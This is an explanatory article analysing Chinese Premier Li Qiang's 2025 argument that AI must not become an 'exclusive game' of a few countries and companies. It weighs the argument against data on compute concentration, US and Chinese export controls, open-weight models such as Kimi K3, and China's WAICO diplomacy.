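# Li Qiang's argument that AI must not become an "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies

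## What did Li Qiang argue in Shanghai in July 2025?

Li Qiang is China's premier, its head of government and second-ranking official after President Xi Jinping. On 26 July 2025, in a short speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, he warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could become an "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies. He argued that countries should share the technology openly, and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to help them cooperate on it. Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO by treaty in July 2026.

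### The setting

WAIC, which began in 2018, is an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting sponsored by the Chinese government. According to Huanqiu's *共绘全球人工智能发展蓝图* (2025), the hosts in 2025 included the foreign ministry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the city of Shanghai. More than 800 companies exhibited, most of them Chinese, though Tesla, Alphabet and Amazon also took part. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported that more than 1,000 people from over 40 countries and international organisations attended the opening. Li was addressing both foreign governments and Chinese industry.

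Some background on how AI models are made and released helps explain Li's complaint. A developer trains a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well. Training takes a great deal of processing capacity, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Running the finished model for users takes additional compute. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Some developers keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone with suitable machines can download, run and modify them.

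The US government restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, including those of the American company Nvidia, and of the equipment for making them. It says the technology could strengthen China's military, Cyprus Mail reported. Nvidia responded by developing China-only chips that comply with the export rules, according to Engadget's *China calls for the creation of a global AI organization*. The controls had not stopped Chinese developers. In January 2025 the startup DeepSeek released an open-weight model that matched leading US systems, though the company had used less advanced chips, as Sobhan noted in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (2025), written for the German broadcaster DW.

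Three days before Li spoke, the White House published its own AI Action Plan. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn said the plan aimed to vastly expand US AI exports to allies in order to keep the American edge over China. The newsletter International Intrigue listed its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and international dominance, and quoted Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". That same week, President Donald Trump signed executive orders to loosen regulation and expand the energy supply for data centres. Li did not mention the United States, but Dawn said he appeared to be referring to Washington's efforts to hold back Chinese AI.

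### The argument, step by step

Li said that a few countries and enterprises currently hold the key resources and capabilities of AI. He warned that if "we" turn to "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions", AI will become the "exclusive game" of a small group of countries and firms. He said countries should share AI openly, and all countries and companies should have equal rights to use it. Bloomberg quoted this central passage most fully, in an article that the South African site TechCentral republished.

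Li's warning about an exclusive game supports his demand only if AI ought, in some sense, to belong to everybody. Very few companies can build a large jet engine, for example, and hardly anyone calls that an injustice. Li left this value judgement about AI unstated in the passage that Bloomberg quoted, but elsewhere in the speech he said that AI should become an international public good that benefits humanity. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported the line in its English article *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025).

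In economics, a public good is something like street lighting, which benefits everyone nearby whether or not they pay, and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Chinese leaders use the term more loosely. In *Full text*, the official English version of his WAIC speech a year later, Xi (2026) included a United Nations resolution and several Chinese initiatives among the international public goods that China provides in AI. The economic definition fits some parts of AI far better than others. A file of published parameters comes close, since a million people can copy it without leaving less for anyone else. A chip does not, because two data centres cannot both have the same chip.

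Even if AI should not be exclusive, Li's conclusion that open sharing is the cure doesn't quite follow. He said that restrictions would make AI exclusive, but his conclusion also requires a separate claim, that AI would not be exclusive without them. A country with no money for data centres and no engineers to staff them would be left out even if there were no restrictions.

He also grouped monopoly with export controls as obstacles, though companies usually cause the first and governments impose the second. A company can loosen its hold on a model by publishing the parameters, but only the US government can lift a US export rule. Li's "we" blames everyone, which is diplomatic but leaves it unclear who would have to do what.

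### Barred from using, or unable to build

The word "exclusive" covers both people who cannot use AI, because nobody will sell it to them or they cannot afford it, and people who can use it but cannot build it. For example, a hospital in Kenya might pay to use an American company's model while no company in Kenya could train a comparable one. China was in a different position in 2025. Its companies built very good models, although US chip export controls made this harder.

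Li's demand and his grievance fall on different sides of this line. Equal rights to *use* AI would help the hospital. They would do nothing for a company that wants to train its own model and cannot buy the chips. His opening claim, though, was about resources and capabilities, which is to say about building, and so were his most concrete complaints: he counted an insufficient supply of AI chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the bottlenecks. (Sobhan's article has these as things that would happen without openness. Dawn and Cyprus Mail have both as problems that existed already, and Bloomberg has the chip shortage as one. That is the likelier reading, given that the chip controls were in force when he spoke.)

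Open-weight models are somewhere in between. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's permission and adapt it to a local language or trade, which is more than a customer can do with a model on someone else's server. But downloading a model does not give them the compute used to train it, so the next model still has to come from someone who has that compute.

### What he proposed

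Li made three proposals, according to a Chinese summary of the speech translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2025). The first was wider access to existing AI, on the principles of openness, sharing and "equal access to intelligence". Li offered China's development experience and products to other countries, especially those in the Global South, a loose name for developing and emerging countries, among which China counts itself. The second was joint innovation, meaning cooperation in basic research, more exchange between businesses and between specialists, and more open-source releases from China. According to China Daily, he meant hardware as well as software. The third was joint governance. Li said that existing rules were fragmented and that countries differed greatly in their regulatory ideas and institutions, and he wanted a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.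 WAICO was part of this proposal.

He also said that AI must remain a tool that humans harness and control, however the technology develops. He may not have meant this as a warning about AI escaping human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2026 collection of comments by China specialists, observed that "controllability" has long been a theme of Chinese AI policy and can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi's first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI came only in July 2026. In 2025 Li listed more everyday dangers: models that make things up, deepfakes and the proliferation of AI.

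Proliferation is an awkward item on that list because Li was also asking for open sharing. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the Chinese foreign ministry published the same day, partly addresses this by limiting its goal for open source to the open flow of "non-sensitive technical resources". Two of the plan's thirteen points bear most directly on Li's argument. In point four, on infrastructure, the ministry calls for faster construction of clean energy, networks, computing power and data centres, common standards for computing, and support for Global South countries in developing AI suited to their own conditions. Point five, on open source, covers cross-border developer communities, secure platforms for sharing basic resources, shared technical documentation and interfaces, and rules on safety and compliance for all of these.

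The plan has no definition of "non-sensitive", so each government would presumably decide for itself what the term covers. The US government already defends its chip export controls by saying that the chips are militarily sensitive. Read literally, the exception would let it keep the restrictions that Li was complaining about. Point two of the plan includes a call to "reduce and eliminate technological barriers", but the plan has no mention of export controls, and its only reference to chips is to low-power ones, as a way to save energy.

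The Chinese plan does not bind anyone. The closest it comes to a duty is point twelve, under which countries that lead in AI should help developing countries with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and data. The foreign ministry attached no funding amounts, quantities of compute or deadlines of its own. Geopolitechs pointed out that the White House plan also favours infrastructure and open innovation. The two plans differ more sharply on who sets the rules. The US plan puts American leadership at the centre of global AI standards, while the Chinese plan makes the United Nations the main channel and calls for respect for national sovereignty and differences in development.

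### Which condition did Li name?

News reports disagree about what Li thinks would turn AI into an exclusive game. Bloomberg quotes him as citing monopoly, controls and restrictions. Sobhan's opening line gives the cause as the lack of a global consensus. Voice of Nigeria's *China's Premier Calls for Global AI Cooperation Framework* (2025) lists fragmented regulation and unequal access.

A new international organisation is an obvious remedy if fragmented rules are the cause. But if restrictions are the cause, the remedy is to lift them, and an organisation can do little unless the governments that impose them agree.

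Bloomberg's version is the best supported, and only Bloomberg quotes the whole conditional statement directly. Engadget also reports that Li warned about "technological monopolies", and Sobhan reports later in the same article that he criticised monopolistic control. Li did call for consensus, but Xinhua reports that he did so while discussing the balance between development and security, and China Daily reports a second call for consensus in connection with fragmented governance. Sobhan and Voice of Nigeria probably combined separate parts of the speech into one sentence.

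The phrase "exclusive game" does not appear in Xinhua's English report or in the official Chinese summary that Geopolitechs translated, so the official summaries can't confirm Li's exact words. Since the Chinese version also omits the phrase, it wasn't cut to soften the speech for foreign readers. Both summaries also leave out the shortage of chips and the restrictions on talent, but keep his offer of shared products, joint research and a new organisation. Summaries always cut material, so the omission doesn't imply that Li's office regretted the phrase. Several news organisations quoted it, and he almost certainly used it or something very close. However, "exclusive game" is a journalist's translation, so any argument based on the exact connotations of the English words relies on the translator's choices.

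### Earlier and later versions

Li had already made much of this argument at WAIC on 4 July 2024, also with three suggestions. Akin Gump's *2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that he asked for joint research, data flows across borders, stable supply chains, free trade in equipment, and an "open, fair and non-discriminatory environment" for AI. The request for free trade in equipment is plainer than anything in the summaries of the 2025 speech. Xi had also used the image of a game at the G20 summit in November 2024, when he warned against AI becoming a game of rich countries.

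Two months after the Shanghai speech, Li raised the theme again at the United Nations in New York, where he spoke about innovation in general. Wang and Xie (2025) reported that he opposed "building walls" and wanted innovation to benefit the whole world.

Xi gave the WAIC keynote himself on 17 July 2026. He said AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and compared what he wanted to a symphony played by many countries. He repeated Li's case for open source, help for the Global South and human control. Li had complained of restrictions without mentioning the reason for them, but Xi was more direct, urging countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. This answers the American justification for the chip export controls. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) also places the speech in the context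 of US-led restrictions.

Li had warned about a few countries and a few companies, but Xi's line is about only one country. Elsewhere in his speech, Xi mentions businesses as benefiting from AI or thriving in a healthy market, and he never complains about corporate power. This may be partly because China's own position had changed. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group wrote in the DigiChina collection that Chinese models were by then approaching the frontier, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model to coincide with the conference. A warning about "a few countries and companies" would have fit China and Moonshot fairly well. This is a guess about the drafting, and Xi's speechwriters may simply have liked the music metaphor, which has no obvious role for a company.

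## Is AI concentrated in a few countries and companies, and would open sharing change that?

Li was right that a few countries and companies hold most of the key resources of AI, but China is one of those countries. The United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI development, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. China's models are among the best in the world, but its chips are years behind.

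### Chips and data centres

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with roughly 6 million for Nvidia. Huawei's flagship chip also has only about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia that year. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

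Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though they rent some of it to others. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which relies on Epoch AI's data, puts China's share at about 11% when measured by electrical power. This probably overstates China's position, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's, but Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total.

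In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of the computing power at one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The researchers bought satellite photographs, identified the cooling units on each building, and worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much power the machines inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips would have been available when each building opened. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. That is about 7% of the compute at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

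The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Horinger may not be China's largest site, since Cottier and Bye think two others probably match or slightly exceed it.

The Chinese developer Z.ai may have a much bigger data center. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the company built a 1-gigawatt site using only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. Horinger's working machines use about 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If Z.ai filled its whole site with similar chips, it would have nearly six times Horinger's compute, or about 40% of Colossus 2's. A site with that much compute is hard to reconcile with Cottier and Bye's ranking unless most of it is still switched off.

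### Models, researchers and money

China's position in models is much stronger. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute behind frontier models, according to Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI data. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI, ranked third on the Vals Index of AI models, behind two models from the American company Anthropic. Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall. Both American companies have since released stronger models.

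AI researchers are spread across more countries than AI chips are. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that China, Britain, Germany, France and Canada each have a significant share of the AI workforce, though the United States attracts the most elite researchers. It also cites an estimate that 42% of top-tier researchers move abroad, which makes the distribution more uneven. China holds about 70% of AI patents and the United States 14%, but patents are a poor guide to who has the best models.

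Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has a small fraction of the leading site's compute. Few governments outside the leading group could afford to build a site like it.

### How much do export controls explain?

US export controls explain part of the gap between the United States and China. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, lacks the machines that print the densest chips, so it can't fit as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates a 73-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei in usable memory in 2026, falling to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows.

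But the software for Chinese chips is also weak. Epoch AI describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Lifting the controls would not fix the software, so some of Nvidia's lead would surely remain, though it's hard to say how much.

The controls explain much less about why other countries are behind. Companies in Japan and Brazil can buy Nvidia's chips, yet hardly any frontier training happens outside the United States and China. Okolo and Raji point to money, education and infrastructure instead. They cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, and note that only 27% of people in low-income countries have access to the internet. Lifting every control would narrow the gap between the United States and China but barely change the position of a country like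 Kenya.

China also has few chips to spare for other countries. Huawei shelved the global launch of its AI chips because demand in China exceeded supply, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Li could fairly reply that US controls on chipmaking equipment contribute to this shortage and so hurt third countries indirectly. But a company with too few chips will usually serve its home market first, whatever the reason for the shortage.

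### Did restrictions make Chinese AI more open?

Li presented restrictions and open sharing as opposites, but there is some evidence that restrictions encouraged open sharing. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around four US policy events. These were the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the chip export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The researchers counted "forks", copies of a project that programmers make to work on themselves, and compared each week with the week before the event.

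Chinese programmers' forks, or copies, of projects related to large language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American programmers. The difference was largest around the export controls. Jin and colleagues also found that after October 2022, China published more papers relative to the United States on working with less compute, for example by compressing models.

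These results are weaker than they appear. The researchers inferred a programmer's country from the time of day, assigning every fork up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the morning in New York. DeepSeek's release of its V3 model about three weeks after the December 2024 controls also gave programmers everywhere a reason to copy language-model code. For papers, the researchers compared counts rather than shares, and China's output of AI research was growing quickly anyway.

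Another problem is that forks measure how much programmers use open projects, not why companies release models. Chinese open-weight releases increased rapidly after 2022, but the government had encouraged open innovation since 2015, well before the chip controls. Jin and colleagues claim only an association, which seems right. The controls plausibly made open models more useful to Chinese developers, but we can't tell from the study how many releases would have happened without the controls.

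### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a good test of Li's remedy because it is close to the frontier and anyone can download it. Moonshot began selling access on 16 July 2026 and published the parameters on 27 July. However, it is hard to find a machine big enough to run it.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text, but which ones it uses keeps changing, so a fast system holds them all in the chips' memory. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's technical summary, the company published the weights (another word for the parameters) in a 4-bit format. With eight bits to a byte, they should take up:

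2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes (GB)

The model takes up 1,400 GB and Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of memory, so ten chips would just hold it. Moonshot chose 4 bits per parameter. At 8 bits, the model would take up 2,800 GB and need twenty chips.

The actual download is somewhat larger, at 1,560 GB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Holding it takes twelve chips. It is larger because the 4-bit format adds a scaling factor for each small block of numbers, and some parts of the model are probably stored more precisely.

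The chips also need memory for the text that users are working on. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, K3 barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the slightly older B200s. The H200 setup in Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* deployment guide uses 32 chips, far more than the bare minimum. The cloud company Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 older H100s at $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

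Chinese commentators noticed the problem too. In *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, 张 (2026) contrasted Moonshot's claim that everyone can use K3 with a minimum "entry ticket" of 2 million, presumably yuan. A hospital in Kenya couldn't justify that expense, but the Kenyan government or a group of universities might.

### What a country gains and what it still lacks

The hospital can pay someone else to run K3. Willison found seven companies offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Chatham House says that K3 is much cheaper to operate than the leading American models. At these prices, an organisation renting Hyperstack's machines would have to produce over four million output tokens an hour to break even, or somewhat fewer if it also counts input. Most users therefore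 save money by buying cheap access rather than by running the model themselves.

Competition between hosts would normally push prices down further, but Moonshot's licence may prevent this. A company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Almost every cloud provider is over that limit, according to the blog Interconnected. Companies that use K3 only internally pay nothing.

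Running a model locally also lets a health ministry, for example, keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to its own medical guidelines. Such adaptation often works well. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official open-weight releases with 1,792 models that others had derived from them. In every size class, the best derived models repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The gains were largest for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a single chip. A poor country may therefore benefit more from a small open model than from K3.

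Many developers already use Chinese models. Chatham House cites a newspaper figure of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen family. The number of users is likely smaller, because one company's servers can download the same model many times. Jin and colleagues found that researchers in the United States and China mention Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. These models almost never appear in American patents, perhaps because companies' lawyers are cautious about naming Chinese technology.

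A country that has downloaded K3 can keep using it, but would need its own compute and training data to train the next model. Compute is scarce even for Moonshot, which had to pause new sign-ups after K3's launch, and Moonshot hasn't disclosed what data it used, according to Nvidia's summary of the model. A country without these resources has to wait for someone to publish a better model when K3 becomes outdated. Nobody is obliged to do so, and Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed limiting foreign downloads.

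### The case against releasing weights

The main argument for restriction is that a developer can't take back a model once it has published the weights, even if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. A developer who waits can still publish later. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban a user, fix a flaw or withdraw the model altogether. It loses these options when anyone can run a copy without its involvement. The same freedom to modify a model that lets people teach it Swahili also lets them train it to stop refusing requests for help with a cyberattack. Chatham House gives security as one reason OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models closed.

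K3's size is not much protection against misuse. Unlike the hospital, which needs a model all year, an attacker may need one only for a weekend. Hyperstack's setup would cost about $1,500 a day, which a criminal group could easily afford.

Supporters of open models reply that closed ones leave most countries dependent on a few foreign companies. Those companies can raise their prices or cut off a country, perhaps because their own government tells them to. Okolo and Raji add that AI systems built on Western data often suit other countries badly. Many American companies also oppose early limits on open weights. By 张's count, 133 organisations had signed a letter opposing such limits by 28 July 2026, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, since people need chips to run them.

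Dependence is a problem, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer to publish. The conflict is greatest for the most advanced new models, whose abilities developers understand least. For translation or routine office work, a smaller or older open model is often good enough, and publishing it adds little to what attackers can already download. There is a reasonable case for releasing these models while holding back the most capable ones until developers understand the risks. This would give the hospital in Kenya most of what it needs, but the newest models would stay with the few companies that can build them.

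## What does China gain from the argument, and does it follow it?

Analysts say the Chinese government has four reasons of its own to want AI shared openly: to discredit US chip export controls, spread Chinese technology, win the support of developing countries, and write international norms that suit China. China's own record on sharing is mixed. Chinese companies publish powerful models that anyone can download, but in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

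### China's own account

Chinese officials describe the policy as help for countries that AI might otherwise leave behind. At WAIC in July 2026 Xi warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", as Chen, Hall and Baptista reported for Reuters. He promised AI cooperation centres with several regional blocs, including the African Union and the Southeast Asian group ASEAN. Ng and Chan (2026) report in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* that China offered 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese AI weather tool that gives early warnings.

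On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, and other departments jointly published a plan for global cooperation on AI. It covers eight areas, including data, access to computing power, open-source communities and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The article does not mention a budget or an amount of computing power.

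These offers are more specific than anything in Li's 2025 plan, but they are small. Five thousand places over five years is 1,000 a year, or ten per country if China divides them among 100 countries. The weather tool could save lives, but neither offer does much about the shortage of compute.

### Discrediting the chip controls

If other governments see export controls as an attempt to monopolise AI, the United States will find it harder to defend them and to recruit allies to enforce them. Li's complaint about "controls and restrictions" and Xi's about overstretching the concept of national security both promote this view. Chen and colleagues reported that Chinese state media increasingly accuse the United States of building an "AI Iron Curtain".

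Chinese companies and officials appear to want the same thing in private. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the conference in which export controls and US blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance. The most common request was for Washington to take Chinese firms off the blacklists.

There is little sign that the public campaign has moved US policy. Most developing countries can buy Nvidia's chips if they have the money, so they have no strong reason to make a diplomatic effort on China's behalf. China also uses this kind of language in other disputes. In April 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson responded to an accusation about the intellectual property of AI laboratories by urging the United States to stop "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026).

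### Spreading Chinese models and hardware

Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, calls the popularity of Chinese open models a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency" on China's AI stack. A stack is the chips, cloud services, models and software that an AI product runs on. She sees WAICO as another way to bring developing countries onto China's stack. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, likewise describes open development and rapid deployment as a national strategy with sustained state support.

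Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, are more concerned about American companies. They argue that as other countries adopt China's regulatory standards, Chinese firms will find it easier to export their models, while American firms will face higher costs and political dilemmas. Even if this forecast comes true, a loss for American firms need not be a loss for the adopting countries, which might get cheaper AI.

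Open-weight models are also an odd way to make people dependent, since users keep their copies and can switch to another developer's model. Hardware is harder to replace. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, Basu (2026) notes that Huawei and other Chinese companies already hold critical positions in the AI infrastructure of several Asian, African and Latin American countries, often because they are cheaper. But it will be hard for China to make the world depend on its AI chips. Huawei has few to export, and practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that its chips were about two generations behind. China's own developers would rather not use them, and still rely largely on Nvidia hardware outside China to train their frontier models.

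The companies may have a simpler, commercial motive. Graylin and colleagues found that text-based AI services earn little in China and that growth now comes mainly from foreign demand. Laboratory leaders described openness as a commercial choice. That choice is expensive because publishing open models relies largely on future revenue, as the Bank of Finland's research institute noted in BOFIT (2026). DeepSeek is a partial exception. It is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and investors expect the state to support it.

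### Winning over developing countries

Basu describes how China has built support at the United Nations. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution linking AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. China and Zambia chair a related group of eighty countries and UN entities on AI capacity-building. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree on positions with friendly governments before UN negotiations.

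Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, says the argument may work because China is offering to protect countries from being shut out of an economy built on AI. She thinks this offer carries more weight in countries without frontier laboratories, which are most of the world's countries. A minister in Nairobi, for example, may care less about China's motives than about whether anyone else is offering a model as cheaply.

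The support may be shallow, though. The General Assembly adopted the 2024 resolution by consensus, so it gives little indication of which countries would side with China in a dispute. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing China's wider programme. The founding of WAICO two months later weakens that point but doesn't refute it, since a government can join an organisation for the training places. Costigan adds that China's claim to be a developing country itself is becoming less convincing as its economic power grows.

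### Norms of sovereignty and development

Basu argues that China used to seek influence by exporting infrastructure, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and is now trying to reshape the norms and institutions of AI governance as well. Basu thinks the goal is a state-centred order in which government control over AI takes priority over individual liberties.

"Respect for sovereignty" is often harmless, as when a country uses it to justify its own privacy law or a model in its own language. But a government could also use it to justify censoring critics with AI, and the principle would make it harder for other countries to object. Basu adds that Chinese models might spread censorship abroad, for example by refusing to discuss the right to protest. Users can try to remove this censorship by retraining an open-weight model, but they cannot retrain a model they use through a Chinese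 company's online service.

It's less clear that China is persuading other governments. Internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, but Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics. Many governments also put development first without Chinese persuasion. Among more than 1,500 submissions to a UN dialogue on AI in July 2026, governments gave priority to capacity-building while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Graylin and colleagues. China also may not apply the norm consistently. Costigan points to Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to avoid relying on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting this, despite its frequent calls for respect for other cultures.

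### From private talks to draft export controls

Ten days before Xi praised open source in Shanghai, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that his government was considering limits on it. Officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to the Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The commerce ministry led the meetings, and the proposals covered both open and closed models, according to Nusca (2026), in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*.

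Two weeks later, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported further consultations, including on whether foreigners should be able to download model weights at all. A limit on foreign downloads alone would be nearly impossible to enforce, because anyone in China who had the file could send it abroad. In practice the government would have to stop companies from publishing the weights.

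That hasn't happened. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights six days after the Financial Times report. Laboratory leaders at WAIC told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Either the leaders did not know about the talks, officials disagreed among themselves, or the government was considering something narrower.

The draft export rules that followed support the last explanation. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Under the proposal, companies could not export the prohibited technologies and would need a licence to export the restricted ones. The prohibited group includes AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and models trained on what the government classes as core national data.

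The rules for restricted models are broader. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, an analysis in a Chinese magazine, explains that a model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of these technical conditions:

- 10^26 or more computing operations
- 2 trillion or more parameters
- a place among the ten most capable models in the world

Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit but exempt because its technology is already public. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which 荣 places in the top ten, is also exempt. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model from the Chinese company Baidu, is over the limit and not exempt.

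New open-source releases would still need a licence, but an automatic one. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told reporters that companies could essentially export as soon as they had filed. People abroad could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on a customer's own machines abroad would need a licence, except for lightweight versions that run on the user's device.

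Public consultation ended on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December. In the meantime, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies. This rule took effect on the day of the announcement.

### Does China break Li's principle or narrow it?

Parts of the draft are easy to reconcile with open sharing. Few people think countries have an equal right to software that writes malware, and the 2025 action plan promised to share only "non-sensitive" resources. The exemption for public technology protects the models most foreign users already rely on.

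The top-ten condition is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a model's rank doesn't establish whether it is dangerous. The condition makes more sense as a way to protect a lead. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited both national security and preventing the outflow of core technologies.

The draft also restricts owning a model more than using one. A hospital in Kenya could keep paying to use ERNIE over the internet, but Baidu would need a licence to install the full model in the hospital's own data centre. The unrestricted option leaves the hospital dependent on a Chinese company. This narrows Li's principle to equal rights to use AI, with an important exception for open-weight models.

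Li asked for all countries to have equal rights to use AI, but the ministry's spokesperson promised extra help with technology exports among WAICO members, for capacity-building, sharing and joint rule-making. Members would therefore get better terms than other countries.

China's treatment of people and companies contradicts Li more directly. He had listed restrictions on the exchange of talent among the obstacles to AI. But by May 2026 the government was requiring some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). In April the NDRC, which published its plan for international cooperation three months later, also blocked Meta's purchase of Manus. Manus is a start-up that developed an AI agent (a program that carries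 out tasks in many steps) in China and then moved to Singapore.

A ban on publishing weights would depart from Li's argument much more than any of this, because open models are most of what China has to share. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that a ban would undermine China's pitch to lower-income countries.

### How the controls compare with American ones

The American and Chinese governments both cite security, and both also want to stay ahead. The American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment are aimed at China. The Chinese draft deals mostly with know-how and unpublished models, and the ministries say it targets no particular country.

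The draft would restrict most people outside China less than US controls restrict Chinese companies. Most people abroad could still use Chinese models and download the open ones, whereas a Chinese developer that cannot buy a chip cannot download a substitute. The two countries' restrictions on models are more alike. Chen and colleagues reported that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's most advanced models over security concerns in June 2026. By early July the US Commerce Department had lifted an export control order on Anthropic's core models, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power over dangerous models.

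China has also tried to control physical goods. In October 2025, less than three months after Li's speech, it announced export licensing rules for rare earths, metals with many uses in electronics. Officials would review exports case by case if the buyer meant to use them for advanced chips or for AI with potential military applications, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The rules applied outside China, as the American chip rules do outside the United States. China suspended them later that year, but Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals, Related Items* (2025) warned clients that they could return in 2026.

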